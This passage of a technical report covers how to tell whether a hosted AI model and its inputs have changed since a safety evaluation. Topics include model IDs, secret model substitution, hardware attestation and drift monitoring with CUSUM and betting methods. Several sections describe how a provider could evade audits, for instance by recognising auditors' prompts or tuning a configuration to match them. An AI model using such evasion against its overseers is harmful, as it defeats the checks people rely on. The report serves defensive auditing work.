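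OpenAI has deprecated both the code and the seed setting, and its newer Responses interface leaves the code out. Other serving software still offers a similar code. By default, vLLM, an open-source program for running models, builds its code from the software version, the way it splits the model across processors, and a hash of the configuration, which covers the model's identity and quantisation. But the operator can replace the code with any text or switch it off, so a reseller that swapped in a cheaper model could keep sending the old code.

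### What providers promise about fixed names

In June 2025, Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, denied that the company had made its o3 model cheaper by quantising it. In a comment quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Sanders wrote that OpenAI never changes a model silently and would release a changed model under a new name. The one exception was chatgpt-4o-latest. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 17 February 2026 as that name's last day.

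Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* makes a more detailed promise that each model ID points to a single snapshot and any updated version gets a new ID. IDs have had no date in them since the Claude 4.6 generation, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is as fixed as a dated ID, even though it looks like a name that moves to the latest version. For some earlier models, Anthropic also accepts short aliases that do move, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, which points to the newest dated snapshot of that model. If an evaluator writes an alias into an attestation, that name may later point to a different model.

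Anthropic's promise covers the weights, but the company says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change under the same ID, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour. It tells customers who notice an unexpected difference that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. The three faults of August 2025 all arose outside the weights, so the effects of changes there are not always minor.

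This exclusion matters more for safety than for most other properties. Suppose an evaluator finds that a hosted model refuses 99% of harmful requests. Some of those refusals may come from a safety classifier, which the provider can retrain or replace without changing the model's name. The attestation would then include the correct model ID but no information about the classifier that produced those refusals.

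A fixed name also stops working when the provider retires the model, and a claim that relies on the name is then no longer bound to any model. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and three months for specialised variants. It may withdraw a preview model with as little as two weeks' notice, and it can retire any model faster if safety or legal compliance requires it. On 22 April 2026, midway through the fingerprint study, OpenAI announced that gpt-4o-2024-05-13 would shut down on 23 October.

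*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) reports 22 model retirements at three providers, with a median of 16.4 months between release and retirement. A model's retirement date can depend on where a customer buys access. Anthropic stopped serving Claude Sonnet 3.7 on its own platform on 19 February 2026, but Google Cloud set a later date for it. An attestation for a rented model should therefore name the host as well as the snapshot.

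The retailer could not assume that a recommended replacement would behave the same way. Groq, a hosting company, suggests OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B as one replacement for Llama 3.3 70B. Ku and Siddiqui gave both models 50 cases that each called for approval or refusal, and the models' decisions differed in 19 of them (38%). When they gave the same model the same case three times, its decision varied in only about 2% of cases. The comparison is rough because the two models ran with different length limits and reasoning settings, but 38% is far above 2%.

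### Substitutions that outside tests miss

A version name is useful only if the company serves the model it names, and the company can save money by serving a smaller one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined what a customer could detect if a provider tried to hide such a swap. The provider might quantise the model, divert only some requests to a cheaper one, or withhold data that would help expose the swap, such as logprobs. It might also recognise an auditor's prompts and use the genuine model only for those.

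Quantisation alone defeated several tests. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish the replies of each of four models from those of its 8-bit copy, using 10,000 samples from each version. Accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, which is no better than guessing. Similar classifiers had reached about 98% when the replies came from different models, and about 80% when they came from larger and smaller models in the same series.

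Asking the models to identify themselves didn't help either. The models could usually name their family and developer, but they gave correct technical details, such as their size or precision, less than 5% of the time. A hidden system prompt could make them give a false name. The MMD test detected quantisation in the smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually at a rate close to its 5% false-alarm rate.

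Diverting only some requests weakens the evidence further. If a provider sends a share q of requests to a substitute, the customer's replies come from a mixture:

P_mixed = (1 − q)P + qP′

Here P is the advertised model's distribution of replies and P′ is the substitute's. The difference between P_mixed and P is q times the difference between P′ and P. The MMD statistic grows with the square of that difference, so

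MMD(P_mixed, P) = q² × MMD(P′, P)

If the provider diverts one request in five, the statistic falls to 4% of its full value. The customer would need roughly 25 times as many replies to have the same chance of detecting the swap.

Logprob tracking and border inputs are far more sensitive than the MMD test, but a provider could learn to recognise the prompts they repeat. It could do the same with the multiple-choice questions of Miao and colleagues, who also use them to estimate what share of requests a reseller has diverted.

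Ristea and Mavroudis describe an even harder case, in which a provider adjusts a new configuration until it matches the old one on the auditor's prompts. Repeating those prompts, however many times, would not expose the change. They suggest splitting the prompts into a public set, which anyone can rerun, and a private set that the auditor replaces over time. If the private prompts reveal a change and the public ones do not, the provider has probably tuned the configuration to the public set. This makes cheating harder, but the auditor still has only probabilistic evidence of whether the model changed.

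### Asking the machine for a signed report

A provider can offer stronger evidence by having its hardware report what is running. RFC 9334, an internet standard for remote attestation, calls the machine that produces this evidence the attester. The verifier compares the evidence with expected values, and the relying party acts on the result. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) build on these roles in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, a public draft from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation.

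Suppose the provider runs the retailer's model inside a trusted execution environment, sealed off even from the provider. A check would work as follows:

1. The retailer sends a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
2. The machine's security hardware has already hashed the firmware, operating system and serving software as they loaded. It puts these measurements m into a report, together with the nonce n and a hash of the public key pk that protects the retailer's connection. It then signs the report (m, n, H(pk)) with a key built into the chip.
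3. The verifier checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificates, checks that n is the number the retailer sent, and compares m with the values recorded for the evaluated system.
4. The retailer checks that its encrypted connection really uses the key pk.

The last step prevents a relay attack, in which a provider passes on a genuine report from a sealed machine while an ordinary machine answers the questions. Many companies use load balancers and content delivery networks that interfere with this step. This equipment decrypts a customer's traffic and re-encrypts it before passing it on, so the customer's connection ends at the equipment and not at the model. Spina and colleagues say this affects most real deployments. A provider can fix it by forwarding the traffic without decrypting it, or by setting up a second encrypted channel inside the first.

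The nonce shows that the chip signed the report after the retailer asked for it. Using a signed timestamp instead lets one report serve many customers, but it needs a trustworthy clock, and anyone who copies the report can reuse it until it expires.

Large language models complicate the process because they run on graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU with a secure mode signs its own report with its manufacturer's key. The MITRE draft requires the nonces for the main processor and the GPU to derive from the same inputs, so that nobody can combine reports from separate machines. A server with eight GPUs must supply eight GPU reports, and if any of them fails, the whole server fails.

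Under the draft, the provider also stores the weights with authenticated encryption, so that an altered file fails to decrypt. This avoids hashing the full weights at start-up, which would take too long for files above 100 gigabytes. Successful decryption proves only that the file was encrypted by someone with the key, who could have encrypted a different model. The evidence should therefore include a digest of the weights, which the verifier would need to compare with the digest in the safety attestation. The draft treats system prompts and filter rules as separate files with their own hashes.

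### Why a check at start-up goes stale

An attestation report can combine a fresh nonce with old measurements. If a machine started three weeks ago, its chip can sign today's nonce alongside hashes from three weeks ago. The report would look the same even if an intruder had since loaded unauthorised code or altered the core of the operating system. Spina and colleagues say that most remote attestation in use today has this gap.

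Their draft adds evidence from the running machine. Every 60 seconds by default, software inside the sealed environment checks parts of the operating system's memory, the programs started since the last check, and the addresses the machine has contacted. The verifier, which in this design sits inside or next to the sealed environment, compares the results with a list of what is expected and issues a verdict of pass, alert or fail. At the default interval, an intrusion would go unexamined for 30 seconds on average.

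An attacker might try to resend old verdicts or stop the reports, so each verdict carries a counter that only goes up, and recipients reject any verdict whose number they have already seen. If a machine sends no report for two intervals (two minutes by default), the system records a failure. A restart begins a new session with no trust carried over. Any failure cancels the compliance statements that depend on that machine, however long they had left to run. A safety attestation linked to such a system could lapse within minutes of a detected change, without anyone having to notice the problem and notify customers.

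MITRE's document is a draft specification for public comment and reports no trials. According to the draft, its basic checks would miss certain hooks, which are small additions that redirect an operating system function while leaving the measured structures intact. The specification covers programs and connections, and leaves changes in the model's answers to separate monitoring tools. A faulty update would pass every check if the provider had approved it and added it to the expected values.

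### Linking a test result to each reply

Remote attestation identifies the software, but the retailer's customers want to know how that software performed in a safety test. Schnabl and colleagues' attestable audits link the test result to the deployed software by running the test, and later serving the model, in sealed environments. Their design also addresses a conflict over secrecy, in which the auditor wants to hide the test questions so that the provider cannot train on them, and the provider wants to hide its weights.

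Both parties first check a signed report from the sealed environment. Each then encrypts its material so that only the environment can open it. The environment runs the test, releases a single score and enters the signed result in a public log. Later, every reply comes with a signed record that links the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the score. If a customer of the retailer received a reply containing a stranger's address, the record would prove to a regulator that the audited model had produced that reply.

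Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a GPU. They compared its costs with those of ordinary servers.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed environment, main processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Main processor with the same number of cores, not sealed | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, not sealed | $0.12 | 202 |

The sealed version cost about 48 times as much as the GPU version. Most of the increase comes from the slow processor, since sealing the environment only multiplied the cost by 2.2. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as small as fivefold on GPUs with a secure mode, but they have not built that version.

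At the prototype's speed, the evaluator's 2,000 leak attempts would take about 30 hours and cost around $12, assuming 100 tokens per reply. That would be acceptable for an audit. But the guarantee covers customers only if their own questions also go to a sealed environment, where a 100-token reply would take 54 seconds.

The hash comparison in this design covers the model's weights. If the retailer sent its system prompt with each customer's question, the April edit would appear in the signed record of every reply but would not stop the environment. To tie the leak result to the whole assistant, the retailer would have to include the system prompt among the measured files, as the MITRE draft proposes.

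### Proofs that do not depend on a chip

Anyone who relies on a sealed environment has to trust the hardware's maker, and often another company too. The MITRE draft distinguishes reports that customers can check directly against the chipmaker's certificates from reports that a cloud company checks for them. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, Amazon both designed the secure hardware and ran the cloud service. Ristea and Mavroudis add that hardware attestation does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system.

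A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a hash of its weights and sends with each reply a mathematical proof that the reply came from weights with that hash. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights. However, creating the proof takes a lot of computing time. Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as orders of magnitude slower, and Cai and colleagues also report a substantial overhead for large language models.

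*TOPLOC* (2025) describes a check that takes less computation. While the model writes a reply, the provider stores a compact record of some of the model's internal values. A checker with the same weights later recomputes those values and compares them with the record. Two machines running the same model can round the values differently, which would make an ordinary hash fail. The scheme therefore uses locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar records for similar values, so the checker can accept small rounding differences and reject large ones.

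The record takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token reply. In its experiments, *TOPLOC* detected every unauthorised change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms, and checking a reply was much faster than generating it. But the checker needs the model's weights, so the scheme suits open-weight models, or an auditor to whom the provider has given access. A retailer without that access could not use it to check a closed model.

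### Trust, cost and cooperation

| Evidence | What the customer must trust | Reported cost | Does the provider have to cooperate? | Could the provider hide a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed name or provider's code | The provider | None | Yes | Yes |
| Outside probing | The customer's own baseline | $0.14 to $146 a year for hourly checks with the cheaper methods | No | Yes, if it recognises the test |
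| *TOPLOC* | A checker who has the weights | About 8 bytes per token, plus the recomputation | Yes | Not in the changes tested |
| Secure hardware | The chipmaker, and sometimes a cloud company | 2.2 times the cost without sealing, in one prototype | Yes | Only if it controls the attestation system or defeats the hardware |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the proof software | Orders of magnitude slower | Yes | Not for the computation that the proof covers |

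Ristea and Mavroudis recommend secure hardware for regulatory decisions, where a provider may have a reason to hide a change, and outside probing for continuous monitoring. That division makes sense, but a small customer cannot choose freely between the two. Large-scale hardware attestation requires special processors, a lot of engineering and a key-management system that, they say, does not yet exist for AI services. A regulator or a very large customer might persuade a provider to build all this. The retailer can record the exact model ID, the host and the announced retirement date, and pay a few dollars a year for outside tests.

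Even if a provider adopted secure hardware, the evaluator would still have to decide which software changes require a new test. A verifier needs a list of acceptable measurements, and any change to the measured software adds an entry. If each code in the fingerprint study stood for a different configuration, the verifier for gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 would have needed 163 entries in two months. The evaluator could not repeat 2,000 leak attempts for each one, so configurations whose differences could not affect leaks would have to share a test result.

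## How can live data be monitored for drift without constant false alarms?

Even if the retailer could prove that it is running the same files as on 1 March, it would not know whether its customers still send the same kinds of messages. It can detect a change, such as the arrival of Portuguese messages in May, by comparing incoming messages with a sample from 1 March. But it has to repeat the comparison for as long as it relies on the attestation, and a test that works well for a single comparison can raise hundreds of false alarms over a year.

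### Inputs, outcomes and the link between them

*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of an expert group hosted by the MHRA, the UK's medicines regulator. It distinguishes three kinds of drift according to which probability changes. Let X be the input and y the correct answer, or label.

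| Kind of drift | What changes | Example at the retailer | Visible without labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate drift | P(X), the mix of inputs | Customers start writing in Portuguese | Yes |
| Target drift | P(y), how common each correct answer is | A courier strike doubles the share of messages that a person should handle | Only indirectly |
| Concept drift | P(y given X), the correct answer to the same input | The returns period falls from 30 days to 14, so "Can I return this after three weeks?" now needs a "no" | No |

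The retailer can look for target drift by counting how often the assistant hands a message to a person. This count is a substitute for the correct answers, so it could also rise because the assistant has started making mistakes. Concept drift cannot be detected in unlabelled data, because the questions and the assistant's replies look the same as before.

Labels can take a long time to arrive. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes banks that predict whether borrowers will default within 12 months. The banks must wait 12 months to check a prediction, so in the meantime they monitor their applicants' characteristics. The retailer could have staff read a sample of replies within a day, but it would have to pay for each one.

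Drift can start in the equipment that supplies the data. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a breast-screening study in which a software update to the scanner changed the images slightly. The recall rate tripled, even though the AI system that read the images had not changed.

### Measuring a change in the inputs

The most widely used measure in banking is the Population Stability Index, or PSI. The operator sorts the data into k bins and compares the share in each bin at baseline, qⱼ, with the share now, pⱼ:

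PSI = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Suppose the retailer sorts its messages by topic.

| Topic | Share on 1 March | Share in June | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 40% | 30% | 0.029 |
| Returns | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |
| Order status | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Complaints | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.118 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial change. The June figure would therefore count as a small change.

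The rule ignores the number of messages, which du Pisanie and colleagues list among the main criticisms of PSI. When nothing has changed, with k bins, n messages on one date and m on the other, PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, whose average is k − 1. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) uses this approximation to check experiments. With four bins and 1,000 messages on each date, chance alone therefore produces an average PSI of 3 × 0.002, or 0.006, so 0.118 is strong evidence of a change. With 50 messages on each date, the average is 3 × 0.04, or 0.12, so 0.118 would be unremarkable.

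A fixed threshold can raise false alarms every day when batches are small. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) drew daily batches from an unchanging set of census records for 30 days and raised an alarm when PSI exceeded 0.2. With 50 records a day, the alarm sounded on all 30 days. With 100 it sounded on 29, with 150 on about 12, and with 200 on fewer than two. An operator can limit false alarms by using simulation to set a threshold that suits the batch size. Du Pisanie and colleagues draw many samples of that size from the baseline shares, calculate PSI for each, and set the threshold so that only a chosen fraction of the samples exceed it.

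PSI also fails when a bin was empty at baseline. If the retailer had sorted its messages by language, the Portuguese bin would have held 0% on 1 March and 20% in June, and the PSI would be infinite. Replacing the zero with a small number makes the PSI finite, but the result depends on the number chosen. The Portuguese bin contributes 0.6 if the retailer uses 1% and 1.5 if it uses 0.01%. A list of new languages would be more useful.

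For quantities with a natural order, such as message length, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bins. It uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = maxₓ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Here F₁(x) is the share of baseline messages with at most x words, and F₂(x) is the share now. If 60% of messages had at most 20 words in March and 48% do in June, and the gap is no wider at any other length, D is 0.12. The test takes sample size into account, but in large samples this can make trivial differences statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues compare two samples of 100,000 bank customers, 50% male in one and 50.5% in the other. The test gives a p-value of 0.15%, although hardly any bank would care about the difference.

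They suggest measuring the size of a change in ways that do not depend on the number of customers, such as the overlap between two distributions, Σⱼ min(pⱼ, qⱼ). For the retailer's topics, the overlap is 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.10, or 85%. An operator can use a significance test to rule out chance and the overlap to judge whether the change is large enough to matter.

Topic and length are crude summaries of text. A finer method uses an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a message so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. If φ(x) is the embedding of message x, the simplest distance between two sets of messages is

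d² = ‖average of φ(x) at baseline − average of φ(x) now‖²

If each message's embedding had only two numbers, baseline averages of (0.2, 0.5) and present averages of (0.5, 0.1) would give d² = 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more. This distance misses changes that leave the average unchanged, such as messages splitting into two opposite groups. If φ also applies suitable nonlinear functions to the embedding, the same formula approximates the MMD statistic used to compare hosted models' replies, which can detect such changes. A permutation test can set the alarm threshold with or without these functions.

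### How well do drift alarms predict a loss of accuracy?

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, before and after COVID-19 arrived in March 2020. Their drift detector, which monitored both the images and the model's outputs, raised an alarm during the first wave, after some delay. But the model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a patient with a condition above one without it, barely changed.

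The stable AUC does not prove that the model was still adequate, because it covered only the 14 conditions the researchers had trained the model to recognise and did not measure how it handled a new disease. Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor inputs as well as accuracy, and that when labels are slow or expensive to obtain, a drift alarm is a good reason to collect new labels.

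Their detector was also more sensitive to changes in some patient groups than in others. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it didn't detect an increase in patients over 65 until it reached 30%. With samples of 500 images, it missed even the largest increase in male patients that the researchers tried. With 4,000 images, which a small clinic might need months to collect, it detected a 40% increase.

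In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested the link between alarms and harm more directly. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or darkening them, and ran two public classifiers on the altered images. An alarm based on each model's internal representation (the numbers in its last layer before the output) fired in 97% of cases, while one based on the outputs fired in 52%.

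The researchers then changed the internal representation only in directions that the output layer ignores. The outputs stayed the same to within 0.0000000000001, so the change could not have made any diagnosis worse. The representation alarm fired in all six of these trials and the output alarm in none.

Badea and colleagues also tried to predict how much each alteration would worsen the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the actual outcome. Predictions based on the average shift in the model's output probabilities had less than half the error of a guess based on the average increase from other alterations. Representation distances did no better than that guess, but one of them gave the best predictions of the loss of AUC. Operators therefore need to decide which kind of performance loss matters before choosing what to monitor.

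Both classifiers had failed to meet the study's quality standard on these images, which weakens the result, but two other models that met a lower standard showed the same difference between the two alarms. *McUDI* (2024), an older study outside medicine, supports the same conclusion. It examined models that predict failures of computing jobs and disks, and found no link between the number of changed input features and the loss of accuracy. In the job data, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test caught most of the real drifts but also flagged nearly every stable period as drift.

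Rotalinti and colleagues, the MHRA's expert group, judge drift by its speed, size, cause and likely impact, so a statistically detectable change is not significant in itself. They use thresholds that the manufacturer sets beforehand for the device's particular use. A screening tool might tolerate more false positives, because they mainly create extra work, while a tool that decides which patients are urgent needs a much stricter limit on missed cases. The group gives no universal thresholds and warns that a minor shift can have serious consequences. By that standard, a large rise in questions about opening hours would matter less to the retailer than a small rise in requests for other people's orders.

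### 438 false alarms a year

If the retailer tests its incoming messages every hour at the 5% level, an unchanged system will produce an average of 0.05 × 8,760 hours = 438 false alarms a year. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. Staff who receive more than one false alarm a day will soon stop investigating them.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured the same problem in language model monitoring. Many companies use a strong language model as a judge to grade their product's replies. Li compared a judge's grades with human grades and ran an ordinary significance test on recent data after every new observation. When nothing had changed, the test still raised an alarm on 75% of the data streams from one dataset and 67% from another.

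The retailer could require stronger evidence from each test. Dividing 5% by the year's 8,760 tests gives a level of about 0.0006% per test, which keeps the chance of any false alarm that year below 5%. But only a large change would then cause an alarm, and the guarantee ends with the year. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that any ordinary test will eventually raise a false alarm if an operator repeats it indefinitely at the same level.

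Engineers who monitor factories usually accept that false alarms will happen and control how often they occur. The average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when the system has not changed. Independent hourly tests at the 5% level have an average run length of 20 observations, or 20 hours. An operator who can tolerate one false alarm a year needs an average run length of 8,760 observations when testing hourly, or 365 when testing daily.

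### Adding up small deviations

The hourly test also discards useful evidence, because each test ignores the results of earlier ones. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ > h

Here xₜ is the latest observation, measured in standard deviations above the baseline average. The allowance k pulls the total back towards zero when nothing has changed, and the maximum stops it from going below zero, so a long quiet period does not delay the next alarm. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift the operator wants to detect, so the common default of 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

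Suppose the retailer tracks the daily share of messages with a question about a delivery address, and there is a real increase of about one standard deviation in that share from day 7 onwards.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xₜ | 0.3 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Sₜ | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

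No single day is unusual, since the highest value is only 1.9 standard deviations above average, but the total climbs after day 7. The next table shows when the alarm would sound at four thresholds, along with long-run averages from a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed data.

| Threshold h | First alarm in this series | Average days before a false alarm | Average days to detect a rise of one standard deviation |
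|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 4, a false alarm | 11 | 3 |
| 1.5 | Day 8, the second day of the rise | 21 | 3 to 4 |
| 3.5 | Day 11, the fifth day of the rise | 200 | 7 |
| 5 | None by day 12 | 940 | 10 |

A threshold h of 1.5 would cause a false alarm about every three weeks, even though it looks ideal in this short series. Raising it to 5 delays detection by about a week but reduces false alarms to one every two and a half years. The delay grows roughly in proportion to h, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially, so a modest increase in the threshold is usually worth the extra delay.

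The statistics company JMP compares CUSUM with the older Shewhart chart, which raises an alarm when one observation is far from average. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, JMP's CUSUM averages 465 observations between false alarms, compared with 370 for the Shewhart chart. The CUSUM figure is half what it would be if the chart tracked only rises or only falls, instead of both. To detect a shift of one standard deviation, CUSUM needs about 10 observations and the Shewhart chart needs 44. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster only for shifts of about three standard deviations or more.

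CUSUM's run lengths depend on assumptions that the retailer's messages may not meet. Questions about delivery rise every December, and Monday's messages differ from Sunday's. The retailer should compare each day with the same weekday and season at baseline where it can, or set h by running the method on past data from a period with no known changes.

### Betting that something has changed

Newer methods provide guarantees that require fewer assumptions about the data. They treat monitoring as a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The operator starts with one unit of imaginary money, W₀ = 1, and after each observation updates it:

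Wₙ = Wₙ₋₁ × (1 + λₙ(xₙ − μ₀))

Here xₙ lies between 0 and 1, μ₀ is its baseline average, and λₙ is the size of the bet, which the operator must choose before seeing xₙ. If the average is still μ₀, each factor has an expected value of 1, so no betting strategy can expect to make money. A large fortune is therefore evidence of a change. Statisticians call W an e-process, and a theorem known as Ville's inequality limits how often it can mislead:

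Pr(Wₙ ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α = 5%, the alarm sounds when the fortune reaches 20. The retailer can check the fortune after every message indefinitely, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

Let xₙ be 1 if message n asks about a delivery address and 0 otherwise, with μ₀ = 10% and a constant bet of λ = 2. A message about an address multiplies the fortune by 2.8, and any other message multiplies it by 0.8. On unchanged data, the expected factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. If the share of messages about addresses rises to 30%, the fortune grows by about 16% per message on a typical run and reaches 20 after about 20 messages.

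A long quiet period slows this down. After 100 typical messages from an unchanged stream, the fortune has shrunk to about 0.00006, and the same rise then takes about 84 messages to detect. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve the problem by starting a new bet of one unit at every observation and adding up all the fortunes:

Mₙ = (Mₙ₋₁ + 1) × (1 + λₙ(xₙ − μ₀))

The guarantee is also different. If the alarm sounds when M reaches 1/α, the average run length is at least 1/α. With a threshold of 10,000, the retailer would get at most one false alarm per 10,000 messages on average. A bet that started when the share rose to 30% would reach that threshold after about 60 messages, no matter how long the stream had been stable.

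Shin and colleagues also show how to ignore changes too small to matter. They monitored the points difference in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games, looking for the average to rise from −1 or below to above +1. With a run length of at least 1,000 games, more than ten seasons, their method detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined.

### Betting methods for language models

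The leak rate is the most relevant quantity for the retailer's attestation. Suppose staff review the replies to suspicious requests and record 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise. The attested limit is 1%, so μ₀ is 0.01. With λ = 2, a leak multiplies the fortune by 2.98 and a safe reply multiplies it by 0.98. If the true rate has risen to 3%, the fortune typically reaches 20 after about 230 reviewed replies. If the rate stays at or below 1%, the chance of the fortune ever reaching 20 is at most 5%.

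Several recent methods monitor harm in this way. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses betting to test whether a model's error rate has exceeded a limit. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether risk has risen too far above the level measured under normal conditions, so harmless changes in the inputs should not cause an alarm.

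Li's monitor reduces the cost of labels by having a cheap language model grade every reply and a stronger one grade a sample. It also tracks each topic separately. When Li simulated a mild drop in quality in only one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it at any of three sampling rates, but separate monitors did. The retailer should also monitor leaks in English and Portuguese separately. Running two monitors gives two chances of a false alarm, so each would need a threshold of 40 instead of 20 to keep the overall chance at 5%.

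The judge, the model that checks replies for leaks, can also change. If the retailer rents it, an update could make the leak rate appear to rise or fall. Li guards against this with 200 replies that people have already graded. The judge regrades one of them after every five new replies, and a separate e-process tracks the gap between its grades and the human ones. The 200 replies and their human grades never change, so only a change in the judge can change the gap.

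Li tested this by replacing one version of Google's Gemini with another that gave slightly higher grades. On the first dataset, the e-process detected the switch in 97% of runs and raised false alarms on 3% of unchanged streams. The Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, detected the switch in only 8% of runs and raised false alarms on 8% of unchanged streams. On the second dataset, the e-process detected the switch in 83% of runs and Page–Hinkley in 40%. The e-process was slow, typically taking about 500 replies to detect such a subtle change.

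All these monitors require the operator to decide in advance what to measure. The method in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) learns what to measure as data arrives. At each step, the program picks a time when a change might have occurred, trains a classifier to distinguish earlier texts from later ones, and bets that the next text will resemble the later ones. The bet is fair as long as the program sets it before processing the next text. To estimate how texts from an unchanged system would score, the method averages the classifier's scores over a small set of baseline texts. Its guarantee becomes exact only as that set grows, but 30 texts were enough in the experiments.

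One version uses a language model to suggest yes-or-no questions about the texts. In a stream of restaurant reviews, the researchers raised the share that mentioned ambience from 52% to 88%, and the program learned to check whether a review mentioned it. The program detected the change faster than monitors with fixed measures.

The researchers also tried the method at the University of California, San Francisco, on notes that an AI system drafts for doctors. After a known model update, the adaptive monitors again responded faster than the fixed ones. The alarm was correct, but the questions showed that the change was an improvement, with doctors less often restructuring the drafts or deleting unnecessary text.

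### Why the retailer must keep the March baseline

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, is a popular method that chooses its own baseline. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it for models that need to keep learning from recent data. It stores a window of recent observations and tries splitting the window into an older and a newer part at many points. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than

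ε = √( (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) / 2 )

it discards older data. Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. With 500 messages in each part and δ = 5%, ε is 0.15, so the share of messages about addresses would have to rise from 10% to more than 25%. With 5,000 in each part, a rise of about 5 percentage points is enough. The window grows while the data is stable, which makes the method more sensitive, and shrinks after a change.

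Discarding old data makes sense for a model that should adapt to its customers, but it is a problem for an attestation because the discarded data may describe the conditions under which the evaluator tested the system. Once ADWIN has adapted to the Portuguese messages, it treats them as normal.

A test with a moving baseline can miss slow drift. Suppose the retailer receives 1,000 messages a week, and the share about addresses rises by half a percentage point every week, from 10% to 20% over 20 weeks. The difference between two consecutive weekly samples varies by about 1.3 points by chance, so a test that compares each week with the one before will usually find nothing. The final week differs by 10 points from a sample of 1,000 messages from 1 March, more than six times the variation expected by chance for that comparison. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using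 Statistical Process Control* reports that, for medical images, window methods tend to be weak at detecting small, gradual shifts and CUSUM is well suited to them. CUSUM has this advantage only if its baseline average stays fixed.

A moving baseline is still useful for finding when a sudden change happened, such as a faulty update. The retailer can run both comparisons, as long as an alarm from one never overwrites the baseline of the other.

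The retailer needs to plan how to store the March baseline. Bin counts are small and contain no personal data, but the retailer cannot use them to answer questions that nobody thought of in March. The original messages are more useful, but they contain customers' names and addresses and may have to be deleted after a set period. If the retailer stores only embeddings, it must also keep the exact model that produced them, because a new embedding model would give different numbers for the same message and cause a false alarm. The manifest should include hashes of the embedding model and the baseline file.

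The retailer should also keep the evaluator's 2,000 attempts, and it should start a new baseline for the attestation only after an evaluator has tested the assistant in Portuguese as well.

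## Does a detected change mean that the safety finding no longer holds?

A change detector can react to something as small as a single step of fine-tuning, which may have no effect on leaks at all.

Even a real loss of safety does not always make an attestation false. Suppose an update raises the true leak rate from 0.3% to 0.6%. The assistant is less safe than it was on 1 March, but it still meets the attested limit of 1%. If the rate rises to 1.2%, the attestation is no longer true of the running system. The retailer therefore has to find out whether safety has fallen and how large the loss could be.

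### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

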